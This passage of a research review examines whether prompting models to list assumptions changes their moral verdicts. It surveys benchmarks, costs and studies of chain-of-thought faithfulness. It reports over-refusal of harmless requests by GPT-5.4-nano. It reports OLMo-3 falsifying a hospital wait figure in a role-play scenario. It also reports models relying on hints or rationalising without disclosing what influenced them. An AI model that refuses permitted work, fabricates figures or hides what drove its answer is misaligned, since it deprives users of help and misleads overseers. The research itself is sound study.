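| Finance | 100 → 62 | 38 → 47 |
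| Medicine | 10 → 12 | 25 → 12 |
| Education | 50 → 0 | 43 → 43 |
| Business | 77 → 23 | 42 → 42 |
| Science | 50 → 2 | 60 → 27 |
| War | 0 → 57 | 58 → 15 |
| Law | 50 → 5 | 5 → 40 |

With reasoning, Grok became far more consistent in four subjects and far less consistent about war. Kimi became more consistent about war and less consistent about law. With only two dilemmas per subject, one unusual dilemma can cause a change this large. The versions of each model with and without reasoning may also differ in their training, so reasoning may not account for all of the change.

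Elkins and Chun's *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) reports a similar drop for Grok, from 0.47 to 0.20. It uses largely the same models and dilemmas, so it doesn't independently confirm the result. The 95% intervals, 0.25 to 0.71 without reasoning and 0.06 to 0.40 with it, also overlap. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.00 in one paper and 0.18 in the other, which suggests a difference as small as Kimi's means little.

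The index also counts some answers as support for an action when they aren't. Disagreeing with "They should not rob the store" isn't the same as endorsing robbery, and disagreeing with the fourth proposal may only mean that the daughter should get her operation. For the second paper, two annotators read 198 responses and found that 39 of the 102 (38%) that the scoring rule had counted as support for the action did not support it. In 25 of those 39, the model's written reasons opposed the action. Some of the apparent inconsistency is therefore confusion about how to answer a negated question. Reasoning may reduce that confusion without making the moral judgment more consistent.

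The prompt in the first paper tells the model to think through the ethics before deciding, but the required output starts with the decision and ends with the reasoning. A model without a reasoning mode therefore has to give its decision before it can write out any reasoning. An assumption-listing prompt with a fixed format would fail in the same way if the verdict field came first.

### Reworded questions

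The evidence on other kinds of rewording is no more consistent. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that a reasoning model gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o. To replicate their study, Himmelreich tested four OpenAI models with the original prompt, which names the trolley problem and asks "Should I pull the lever?", and with three variants. One reversed the order of "Yes or No", one described the scenario in full, and one asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers in 100 runs.

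| Dilemma and model | Original | Reversed | Described | "Permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Trolley, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini (reasoning) | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
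| Footbridge, o3 (reasoning) | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

On the trolley problem, the reasoning models were much more consistent than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o-mini was nearly as consistent without reasoning. GPT-4o's low figures mostly reflect refusals and evasive answers, which made up about 70% of its responses to the first two prompts. On the footbridge case, the reasoning models varied widely, while GPT-4o never answered "yes". Refusals explain part of this variation, since o3-mini refused 86% of the time under the original prompt and never when the prompt described the scene. Some variation is also legitimate, because a person can think it permissible to pull a lever without thinking that one should.

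Madur's study included ten scenarios, each worded two ways. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs, with or without reasoning, so there was little room for improvement. Claude and DeepSeek each dropped from ten to nine with reasoning on. Madur also tested three versions of ten other scenarios, varying details such as nationality or age. Reasoning reduced the number of scenarios with inconsistent verdicts from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for GPT-5.5 and Qwen, while Claude and Gemini stayed at one. With so few scenarios, these changes are only suggestive.

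Trivial edits, such as an added remark about the weather, flipped 26.9% of QwQ-32B's verdicts, compared with 12.9% to 21.2% for the other three reasoning models van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested. QwQ-32B's chains of thought often went back and forth between alternatives without settling on a consistent view, so a long chain of thought evidently doesn't guarantee a stable verdict.

Rewriting a question can also change the verdict on its own. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a model retell the posts neutrally in the third person, 27.3% of verdicts flipped, although two reviewers who checked 100 altered posts of all kinds found that every one preserved the conflict. If a prompt replaces a loaded question with neutral ones, the new verdict may therefore reflect a change of narrator as well as the removal of "abandon". The neutral version in a framing-gap test should keep the brother's voice and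 change only the loaded word.

Researchers could adapt the design of *OMIT the Action* (2026) to test whether listing assumptions changes a model's verdict. The paper measures omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than harm from failing to act, and presents each dilemma in several framings. One prompt has the model think step by step. Another has it give a tentative answer, then one sentence making the strongest case for the opposite, then a final answer. Researchers could run an assumption-listing prompt on the same framings and compare the answers with those from the other two prompts. They would first have to drop the rule that the model must answer "yes" or "no" without hedging.

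## Whether listing improves moral judgments, and what it costs

Listing assumptions may change a model's verdict without improving it. Among prompts with published results, the most similar to assumption listing is First-Principles, which has the model break a case into "fundamental truths" before judging it. This brought three of four leading models closer to human verdicts on long Reddit disputes, but all four did slightly worse on short, easy cases. It also used about two to five times as many tokens as a plain prompt, and simpler prompts without a listing step did about as well on the disputes.

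### What counts as better

Researchers mostly measure improvement by how often a model's verdicts match people's verdicts on the same cases. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but it treats the people's verdicts as correct. That is a serious problem for loaded questions, because the people read the same wording as the model. If most of them accept the word "abandon" and find the sister at fault, a model that questions the word and clears her is marked wrong.

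Suppose people label 100 loaded questions, and neutral wording would have changed their verdict on 20 of them. The figures below are invented and assume only two possible verdicts.

| | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on the 80 questions where wording made no difference | 64 | 68 |
| Matches on the 20 questions where loaded wording changed the label | 16 | 6 |
| Agreement with labels for the loaded wording | 80% | 74% |
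| Agreement with labels for the neutral wording | 68% | 82% |

Listing assumptions has made the model much less dependent on slanted wording, but its score on the original labels has fallen by 6 points. Researchers could detect this by collecting labels for both the slanted and neutral wordings. Neutral wording still wouldn't remove a premise that most labellers already hold, such as that looking after a mother is a daughter's job.

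Experts can instead rate the model's reasoning, as in *MoReBench*, which uses criteria from philosophers. They can then give credit for pointing out that nobody has asked the mother, whatever the verdict. But the verdict can still be bad when the reasoning is rated highly.

A third standard is how little the verdict changes when the case is reworded. This needs no labels, but a model that always found nobody at fault would get a perfect score, so this standard is useful only alongside other evidence that the verdicts are sensible.

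### Short cases and long disputes

Thomas and colleagues compared First-Principles with a plain prompt on two collections of labelled cases. ETHICS contains short scenarios, such as "I made a bonfire out of electronics with toxic components", which the model must call acceptable or unacceptable. Scruples contains longer accounts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, with five possible verdicts. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the labels. It also includes results for a prompt that only adds an instruction to think step by step.

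| Model | ETHICS: plain | Step by step | First-Principles | Scruples: plain | Step by step | First-Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 92.0 | 50.3 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.7 | 91.6 | 90.8 | 54.6 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6 | 92.2 | 91.2 | 34.8 | 31.7 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek | 87.7 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 49.3 | 48.8 | 59.0 |

On ETHICS, First-Principles scored lower than the plain prompt with every model, by 0.6 to 2.9 points. On Scruples, it scored 8 to 15 points higher with three models and 3 points lower with GPT-4.1. Step-by-step reasoning raised Scruples scores only for Claude, so reasoning before answering doesn't by itself explain the gains for Gemini and DeepSeek.

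Thomas and colleagues ran each test once, and they tried First-Principles on 400 cases from each collection (200 for Claude), compared with 850 to 1,700 for the plain prompt. If the two sets of cases are treated as independent samples, the margin of error on each difference is about 3 to 4 points for ETHICS and 5 to 8 for Scruples. The four losses on ETHICS and GPT-4.1's loss on Scruples could therefore be due to chance. The three gains on Scruples exceed the margin of error, though Claude's only barely does.

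The paper's counts are also inconsistent. The introduction lists "176 total instances" in the benchmark, but in the appendix 176 is the number of combinations of model, prompt and collection. The appendix also gives the total number of evaluations as 71,203 in one place and 77,753 in another. These inconsistencies don't change the accuracy scores, but they are one more reason not to rely on small differences.

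The labels may explain some of the losses on ETHICS. In one scenario, the narrator offers a "chubby" friend a sweater with vertical stripes for picture day because stripes are slimming, and the label is "acceptable". A model that listed its assumptions might notice that the friend never asked for help to look slimmer, and call the offer unacceptable. That answer would count as an error, even though the doubt behind it is reasonable.

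First-Principles also names a value, "Conformity", which may help with this kind of scoring because conforming means doing what most people expect, and the labels record something close to that. But when "Self-Direction" replaced it, Claude still scored 60.7% on Scruples, 6 points above the plain prompt, so "Conformity" probably accounts for only part of the template's gain. Thomas and colleagues didn't test the template without a value, which would be closer to an assumption-listing prompt.

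### Prompts that list nothing

Other prompts improved the Scruples results without breaking the case into facts. Role Prompting tells the model to act as an ethics professor. Few-Shot shows it a few other cases with their correct labels but no reasoning. The table gives each prompt's gain over the plain prompt in percentage points. It also includes the gain for Value-Grounded, which takes the model through a supplied list of values.

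| Model | First-Principles | Value-Grounded | Role Prompting | Few-Shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −3.3 | +5.4 | +9.3 | +3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +8.4 | +6.1 | +5.9 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +14.5 | +2.3 | +13.1 | +12.5 |
| DeepSeek | +9.7 | +7.8 | +7.9 | +9.4 |

Role Prompting helped all four models and had the highest average gain, about 9 points against 7 for First-Principles. It had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had each model write several acknowledgments of its role and kept the one that scored best on a set of development cases. Few-Shot had an advantage too, since its examples came from the same collection as the test cases.

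For Gemini and DeepSeek, the labelled examples in Few-Shot helped nearly as much as First-Principles, which breaks the case down. The examples mainly teach a model how Reddit users apply the five labels, such as when they blame everybody and when they blame nobody. Many of the plain prompt's errors may therefore have come from misunderstanding the labels rather than the moral question. First-Principles contains no examples, so it must work in some other way, but its gain may also have little to do with finding hidden premises.

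Thomas and colleagues also made small edits to 200 ETHICS scenarios, such as adding a negation or changing who acts. Half of the edits should change the verdict. Accuracy was 4 to 5 points lower on the edited versions than on the originals with First-Principles, and 3.5 to 5.5 points lower with the plain prompt. Breaking the case down evidently didn't make the models more reliable when the wording changed, although none of the edits was designed to slant the question.

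### First-Principles in smaller open models

*Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, where the First-Principles template originated, reports better results. It tested 12 open models on four collections:

- Value Kaleidoscope, where the model decides whether a named value supports or opposes an action
- UniMoral, where it chooses between two courses of action
- MoralCoT, a set of 148 short stories about rule-breaking, such as cutting in line
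- a part of ETHICS about duties, different from the part Thomas and colleagues used

The table gives the average accuracy of the 12 models, calculated from the published scores.

| Collection | Verdict only (%) | Reasons first (%) | Value-Grounded (%) | First-Principles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope | 68.5 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
| UniMoral | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| MoralCoT | 58.3 | 61.6 | 63.1 | 67.2 |
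| ETHICS (duties) | 59.1 | 63.5 | 61.4 | 67.7 |

First-Principles gained about 7 points over asking for a verdict alone, roughly twice the gain from either of the other prompts. Some of its lead comes from selection. The researchers chose it from six reasoning strategies because it had the best average with two of these models on these same collections. Still, it beat the verdict-only prompt with all 12 models on the ETHICS cases about duties, which selection based on two models can't explain.

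These scores counted only the verdict, so a prompt couldn't raise them just by making the model write the items it requested. They therefore don't measure whether the "truths" the models listed were true, or whether they included the premise the verdict depended on. The paper claims that structured prompts also make the reasoning more coherent, but it supports this only with examples.

The paper presents six cases to show that different prompts succeed and fail on different questions, but every printed response chooses or leans towards the labelled answer. This includes the two cases in which First-Principles and the value-based prompt supposedly go wrong by applying abstract principles too rigidly. The responses to the verdict-only prompt also contain a few sentences of reasoning, so that prompt may not have prevented the models from reasoning first.

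GPT-4 wrote the labels in Value Kaleidoscope, and people checked them. In UniMoral, the labels seem to be individual annotators' choices, and the model receives the annotator's self-description along with the case. In one case, a doctor has a single organ for transplant and two patients, a child and a renowned scientist. The "correct" answer is to save the scientist, and the annotator is a retiree who often reflects on the importance of knowledge. A model that gives this answer has guessed what one retiree would do, which is a different skill from judging well.

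### An early success that didn't last

Researchers noticed early on that asking a model to reason could lower its accuracy on moral questions. In *Let's Do a Thought Experiment*, Ma, Mishra and colleagues (2023) tested Google's Flan-PaLM on pairs of one-sentence scenarios, such as driving very fast on a racetrack and driving very fast in the suburbs. The model had to decide which, if either, was clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. It got 57.1% right with a plain prompt and 53.2% when told to think step by step.

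The "Thought Experiment" template comes from the paper's own method, in which the model first answers its own questions about a case. This method raised accuracy to 66.2%. For the sentence "I cut many of the children's hair last week", the model asked why the narrator had done it and whether the children were happy with the result. Like asking whether the mother wanted to go into the home, these questions seek missing facts, but here the model supplied the answers itself. A correct guess does no harm in a test scenario, but a wrong guess about a real family could mean condemning someone for something that never happened.

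Step-by-step reasoning was not harmful in itself. When Ma and colleagues added five solved examples with reasoning they had written, the model scored 75.3%, compared with 68.0% for examples without reasoning and 72.7% for thought experiments. The model seems to have needed examples of relevant reasoning. Ma and colleagues tested only one model on one task, and warned that some scenarios left out too much detail to have a clear answer.

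When Thomas and colleagues tried the method on newer models, accuracy was 3 to 20 points lower than with the plain prompt on ETHICS and 10 to 23 points lower on Scruples. They used only 100 cases from each collection, or 50 for Claude, but the largest losses are far too big to be due to chance. Gemini matched the Scruples labels 15.4% of the time, less than the 20% expected from guessing at random among five labels.

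A score that low suggests a problem with the test. The only version of the template printed in the paper has the model ask whether fulfilling a "request" is safe, which makes sense for a harmful request but not for a family quarrel. Thomas and colleagues say they adapted each strategy to each task, but they don't print the adapted wording. They suggest the score is low because models lose track of the moral question as their reasoning gets longer. Both explanations may be true, and the result is weak evidence against a short list of premises.

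### Long cases with scattered facts

The difference between the ETHICS and Scruples results may be due to the length of the cases. In a long post, the important facts may be several paragraphs apart, and listing them puts them in one place. A one-sentence case has no scattered facts to collect. If so, a list would help when a post spends three paragraphs on the mother's health, the sister's job and the drive to the home, but not when it only asks "Was my sister wrong to abandon our mother?"

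The other results don't fit this well. First-Principles improved accuracy on Value Kaleidoscope, where a typical situation is "putting an injured animal out of its misery", and on the ETHICS duty cases, which are also short. The 2023 thought experiments helped with single sentences. Role Prompting helped with long posts, though it doesn't involve gathering facts.

Besides the difference in length, Scruples has five verdicts instead of ETHICS's two, its cases come from real quarrels, and models score much lower on it with the plain prompt. The lower scores may matter most. The four models in *ProMoral-Bench* already matched 88% to 95% of the ETHICS labels with the plain prompt, so extra reasoning could make more verdicts wrong than it could correct. Most of the gains came where models scored below about 75% with the plain prompt.

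Difficulty doesn't explain everything, though. GPT-4.1 had as much room to improve on Scruples as DeepSeek did and gained nothing from First-Principles. Among the open models, Llama 3.2 3B was the weakest on the cases about duties and improved by only 2.4 points, while Mistral Large was the strongest and improved by 8.1. The method may help only models that can produce a useful breakdown but would get the answer wrong without one.

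Length is a plausible explanation, but it has not been tested directly. Researchers could write each case once in three sentences and once in three paragraphs, with the same relevant facts and possible verdicts, and run both versions with and without the list. If listing helps because the facts are scattered, it should help more with the long versions.

Scores on these collections may also be the wrong measure for loaded questions. The nursing-home question is a single sentence, and it is difficult because of what it leaves out and because it uses the word "abandon". No case in these collections is paired with a neutrally worded version, so the scores can't show whether a list helps with these difficulties.

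### Scores that count what the prompt requests

Cooper and Velásquez measured the reasoning instead of the verdict. They gave four models 100 everyday dilemmas and compared their story format with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. A judge model counted how many affected people each answer named and how many uncertainties it mentioned. With step-by-step reasoning, 15% to 31% of answers named at most one affected person, and 50% to 72% mentioned no uncertainty. With the story format, about 1% or less named at most one affected person, and 1% to 25% mentioned no uncertainty.

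These improvements are large, but the score counts what the prompt tells the model to write. A model could score well by mentioning a neighbour and saying that nobody can predict the future. The result shows that the models follow the instructions, but no human rated the answers, and the score doesn't measure whether the decisions were better.

Scoring an assumption-listing prompt by counting premises would have the same problem, because almost any model told to list premises will list more of them than a model that isn't. Researchers could score the prompt more fairly by comparing the premises with a reference list or by measuring something the prompt doesn't mention.

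Length also accounts for some of the effect. According to the paper, Grok's stories were about one and a half times as long as its ordinary answers, while the other models' stories were five to seven times as long. After adjusting statistically for length, the story format still increased both counts for GPT-5.4-nano and Grok, but the effect was close to zero for the two Claude models. The Claude models' stories named more people because they were longer.

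Cooper and Velásquez also tried a long step-by-step prompt that told the model to consider every relevant perspective and state its uncertainty before deciding. At most 3% of those answers named one affected person or none, and at most 14% mentioned no uncertainty. Three of the four models still named clearly more people with the story format, but the two Claude models left out uncertainty less often with the long prompt (0% and 4%) than with the story format (about 20% to 25%). Most of the benefit seems to come from telling the model what to include, and an assumption-listing prompt can do that without a story.

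### What listing costs

The table shows the average number of tokens per case in Thomas and colleagues' tests. The counts appear to include the prompt and the case, since a model doesn't need 600 tokens to write a label and a confidence score.

| Model | ETHICS: plain → First-Principles | Scruples: plain → First-Principles | Scruples: Role Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 128 → 494 | 605 → 1,421 | 749 |
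| Claude Sonnet 4 | 264 → 727 | 839 → 1,738 | 1,002 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 198 → 390 | 630 → 1,300 | 761 |
| DeepSeek | 127 → 628 | 554 → 1,668 | 927 |

First-Principles added about 670 to 1,110 tokens per case on Scruples. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that is around one cent per question, or about $7,000 to $11,000 for a developer who adds the instruction to a million such questions.

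In the three models it helped, First-Principles used about 4,600 to 11,500 extra tokens for each additional verdict that matched the label, while Role Prompting used about 1,000 to 4,700 across all four models. If agreement with Reddit were the only aim, there would be little reason to choose First-Principles over Role Prompting. On ETHICS, First-Principles used extra tokens without improving accuracy.

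The brother may still find a list useful when the verdict stays the same, but reading it takes time. He can read the five premises of the nursing-home question in a few seconds, while a story that follows every decision two steps ahead for each member of the family takes minutes, and the premise he most needs to see may be somewhere in the middle of it.

Extra deliberation can also make a model too cautious. With the story format, GPT-5.4-nano refused 23.6% of 250 harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, up from 13.6% with step-by-step reasoning. Refusal rates for the other three models did not change significantly. A developer who adds an assumption-listing prompt to every conversation should therefore check whether the model still answers ordinary questions.

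## Whether the list shapes the verdict or only precedes it

Suppose a model finds the sister at fault when it answers the nursing-home question directly, but clears her when it lists its assumptions first. The premises on the list may still have had nothing to do with the change. There are three possibilities:

- **The content matters.** The model writes that the mother's objection is only assumed, and this makes it less ready to condemn the sister.
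- **The extra text matters, whatever it contains.** Any cautious paragraph before the verdict would have had the same effect.
- **The list is a preamble.** The question and the instructions had already settled the verdict before the model wrote its first premise.

Nobody appears to have tested whether listing assumptions changes a model's moral verdict or only precedes it. Experiments on other kinds of reasoning suggest that text placed before a moral verdict can change it, especially if the text argues for a conclusion. But on simple moral questions, small models often seem to have an answer before they write anything.

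### How earlier text affects the verdict

A model's verdict depends on all the text before it, including any list. If q is the question with its instructions, L is a list and v is a verdict, the chance of that verdict is

P(v | q) = Σ P(L | q) · P(v | q, L),

where the sum covers every list the model might write. If the list is a preamble, P(v | q, L) is about the same for all of them. If the list matters, this probability differs from one list to another.

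Comparing different questions can't show whether the list shapes the verdict, because a harshly worded question may produce both harsh assumptions and a harsh verdict. Repeated runs of the same question are more informative, since only the lists differ, but those lists will vary in length and tone as well as content.

Listing a premise can also entrench it, because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. If the model lists "the sister abandoned their mother," it repeats the brother's accusation as its own statement. The wording "you describe the move as abandonment" is safer because it attributes the description to the brother.

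Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, found signs of entrenchment when they added a nudge to moral questions. The nudge was a claim, with no reason given, that experts or most people favoured one answer. When that answer differed from the labelled one, nine models gave up the labelled answer 37.1% of the time on average, and 50.7% of the time when they reasoned briefly first.

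Much of this increase comes from one very small Llama model, whose rate rose from 11.5% to 90.7%. Without it, the average rises only from about 40% to 46%. According to the paper's text, seven models gave in more often, but its table shows six.

Kim and Flanigan also classified 250 chains of thought in which a model had given in to a nudge on a moral question. In 81.6% of them, the nudge had become part of the reasoning. In only 16%, the model reasoned to the labelled answer and then gave the other one.

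The paper's further conclusion that models can't tell helpful nudges from misleading ones on moral questions is doubtful. All nine models matched the labels about half the time before any nudge, as if they were guessing. Thomas and colleagues' models did far better on another sample from the same collection, so the reformatted questions or their labels may be faulty. If the labels were arbitrary, models would follow "helpful" and "misleading" nudges equally often even if they could tell good advice from bad. The increase in yielding was about the same for both kinds of nudge, so it doesn't depend on the labels.

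A nudge is like the word "abandon" in that both convey a judgment without giving a reason. But Kim and Flanigan didn't prompt the models to identify the nudge, whereas asking for a list of assumptions would. When they told the models to judge independently of outside opinion, the rate of yielding to misleading nudges fell to 16.3%, so a similar instruction might make listing assumptions safer.

Models can also build on a premise they have spelled out. Chen, Zi and colleagues (2026), in *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid*, found that models that had stated the assumption behind a prejudiced remark often drew further prejudiced conclusions from that assumption. The researchers were trying to provoke this, so their results don't show how often it would happen with an ordinary question.

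### Testing the list

Researchers can separate the three possibilities by altering the list before the model gives its verdict:

1. Have the model write its list without a verdict, and save the list.
2. Give the model the question, the listing instruction and the unaltered list, and ask only for a verdict. Repeat this many times.
3. Do the same with the list deleted.
4. Replace the list with filler of equal length, such as instructions for repotting a plant.
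5. Reverse one premise, so that "the mother objected to the move" becomes "the mother asked to move".
6. Restore that premise and add an irrelevant one, such as "the move took place on a Tuesday".

The table gives invented results for three idealised models. Each figure is the percentage of runs in which the model finds the sister at fault.

| What the model receives | Content matters | Extra text matters | List is a preamble |
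|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, no listing instruction | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Instruction and its own list | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Instruction, list deleted | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| Instruction and filler | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| "The mother asked to move" | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Irrelevant premise added | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The first two rows are the same for all three models, so researchers can't distinguish the models by comparing verdicts with and without the prompt. With 100 runs per row, a difference of less than about 14 points could be due to chance. Researchers could also test whether the list's cautious tone changes the verdict by using filler that copies the tone but leaves out the premises.

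Reversing a premise is especially informative because it predicts which way the answer should change. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses this approach. Each edit has a known target answer, and the paper counts how often the model switches to it. Counting all wrong answers would also include cases where the edit confused the model.

In the nursing-home case, a fall from 40% to 10% would show that the model uses the list's premise about the mother's wishes. If the figure stayed at 40%, the list might merely precede the verdict, but the verdict might also depend on another premise, such as how often the sister visits. The researchers should reverse the other premises before deciding between these explanations. If the remark about Tuesday changed the verdict as much as the reversal did, the model would be reacting to any change in the list.

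Even a large fall after the reversal shows only that the model can use a listed premise. "The mother asked to move" is new information, and a sensible model would respond to it anywhere in the prompt. The deletion test shows whether the model needed the list to reach its original verdict.

The altered list must also contain no conclusion. In tests on arithmetic problems, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models given a finished chain of thought tended to take the answer written in it without working through the steps. If the list ended with "so the sister did wrong", the model might repeat that sentence and ignore the reversed premise. The same models did work step by step towards the answer when they wrote their own reasoning, so a test that supplies finished text can underestimate how much a model relies on steps it writes itself.

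### Removing or replacing the reasoning

Researchers have tried most of these alterations on chains of thought. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Lanham and colleagues did experiments in 2023 in which they cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it to see whether the models changed their answers.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models from Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of yes-or-no question, including whether a social interaction was acceptable. For each model and kind of question, they took 50 correct responses and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. At most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations, and both exceptions involved questions about sports. The models therefore usually reached the same verdict on social interactions without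 their reasoning.

Using only correct responses may have made the reasoning look less necessary than it is, because a model is more likely to get a question right if it can answer without reasoning. The models also changed their answers more often when the researchers substituted reasoning that led to the opposite answer. On questions about historical anachronisms, every model did so more than half the time. A model can therefore have an answer before it reasons and still change it when the reasoning supports a different one.

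In *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues made a similar substitution on moral dilemmas, replacing models' reasoning with essays in which experts argued for opposing actions. An essay for the opposite action changed the model's choice in 80.7% to 92.3% of cases, depending on the model, while an essay for the action it had already chosen changed it in 1.3% to 9.6%. One model's identity is uncertain because the paper's text lists three open-weight models, but its table replaces one of them with GPT-5-mini, which isn't open-weight.

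Chiu and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are probably faithful in this setting, meaning that the stated reasoning helps produce the answer. Their result does show that text placed where a model's reasoning would go can control its moral choice. But that text consisted of essays with arguments for a particular action, so the models may simply have adopted the essay's conclusion. A list of premises contains no such argument and would probably have a weaker effect.

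### Whether extra text is enough

Filler text is the best check on whether extra text alone changes a verdict. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used a version of this check to study whether models act on their own moral judgments. In one scenario, Dana records emergency-room waits at a hospital. The average wait is 38 minutes, but the hospital gets a bonus if the average is below 30, and that money pays for three jobs, including hers. The small open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct chose the honest figure when asked what Dana should do, but when told that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

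OLMo-3 acted against its own judgment in about a fifth of the scenarios that passed screening, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar gap. Reasoning about the stakes before choosing reduced both models' dishonest or otherwise wrong choices more than a non-moral task of the same length did. The content of the reasoning therefore mattered, at least for these small models choosing their own actions, which is a different task from judging another person.

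The reasoning also tended to push models towards whatever rule the scenario stated, even when following it did harm. When following a written approval rule would hurt someone who wasn't present, reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B towards the rule. With Llama, the effect shrank to about a seventh of its usual size. A premise list could create a similar problem. If it includes "adult children owe their parents hands-on care", the model might apply that principle more strictly than if it were unstated.

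*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) also provides some evidence that extra steps aren't enough. The researchers had six OpenAI models answer 100 moral questions, either freely or in four steps that began with identifying the key moral issue. The models could use any ethical theory or had to keep to one they were assigned.

| | Any theory (% correct) | Assigned theory (% correct) |
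|---|---|---|
| Four steps | 60.8 | 53.4 |
| No set steps | 53.8 | 54.0 |

The steps raised accuracy by 7 points when the models could choose their considerations, but not when the researchers chose the theory for them. If extra text were all that mattered, the steps should have helped in both cases. However, this comparison doesn't test filler text of equal length, and an unsuitable theory might have cancelled out any benefit from the steps.

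### Detecting the verdict before the reasoning

A deletion test infers what the model would have answered without its reasoning. Researchers can also look for the answer inside the model with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Cox and colleagues recorded this activity just before the reasoning began, as a list of numbers x. They averaged it over training questions that the model later answered "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

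w = μ_yes − μ_no.

For a new question, the probe measures how closely x points in the direction of w. Its score, called AUC, is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1. The accuracies in the next table are averages over the five models, calculated from the published figures.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | AUC before reasoning |
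|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 85.8 | 85.6 | 0.993–0.998 |
| Anachronisms | 78.4 | 79.6 | 0.988–1.000 |
| Sports | 72.2 | 81.5 | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6 | 78.2 | 0.688–0.878 |

The probe predicted social verdicts almost perfectly, and reasoning didn't make those verdicts more accurate. On logic questions, where reasoning helped, the probe did much worse, presumably because the models worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

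A probe might detect something related to the verdict, such as how unpleasant the described behaviour is, instead of the verdict itself. Cox and colleagues therefore tried steering, which here meant adding the direction w to the model's activity as it wrote. This changed answers more often than adding an unrelated direction of the same size. When steering pushed a model to a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented a premise to support it, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. At other times the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. A model that had already decided against the sister could likewise invent the premise that her mother had begged to stay at home.

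These results apply only partly to the nursing-home question. The social questions were easy, and answers rarely changed in the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues steered. In larger models, the verdict on a difficult family dispute may form later.

Studies of other decisions disagree about when the answer forms. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could often predict, before a reasoning model began writing, whether it would call an outside tool. Steering reversed 7% to 79% of these decisions, depending on the model and test, and the model often wrote reasons for its new choice. *Why2Speak* (2026) found the opposite in a model that can act or abstain. Three quarters of the way through the model's reasoning, a probe still predicted the decision no better than the input text did (AUC 0.64 to 0.68), but by the end its AUC was 0.976. According to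 the paper, a probe placed after the reasoning may just read an answer the model has already written down.

*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) trains probes to predict, before any reasoning, whether the model will rationalise a hinted answer. Chains of thought alone can't reveal this. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva looked for "early commitment", a verdict that appears in the first third of the analysis, but where the model writes its verdict doesn't show when it reached it.

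Other internal evidence needs similar caution. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that about 5% of the neurons their software picked out on moral prompts had ethics-related labels. They stress that only an intervention can establish how much a neuron contributes to the verdict, and that neither this share nor a high ranking is enough.

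### Whether models mention what influenced them

A list that affects the verdict may still leave out a stronger influence. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models explain biased answers without mentioning the bias. In one test, the correct answer to every worked example was "(A)", which made the models more likely to choose "(A)" on the next question.

Later studies often add a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C isn't the model's original choice. If the model switches to C, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. A 2025 Anthropic study cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that reasoning models usually relied on such hints without mentioning them. Another study, described in *Lie to Me*, found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but it tested only one kind of hint.

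*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is plausible, because a hint might lead a model to an argument that then helps determine its answer. An explanation that gave only the argument would be incomplete but could still be faithful.

In the nursing-home question, "abandon" plays the role of the hint. A list could contain all five premises and still not mention that this word made the model's verdict harsher. Researchers could check for this by comparing the model's responses to the loaded and neutral versions of the question. If the verdict changed but neither list mentioned the wording, the lists would have missed something that influenced it.

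### Reasons given before and after the verdict

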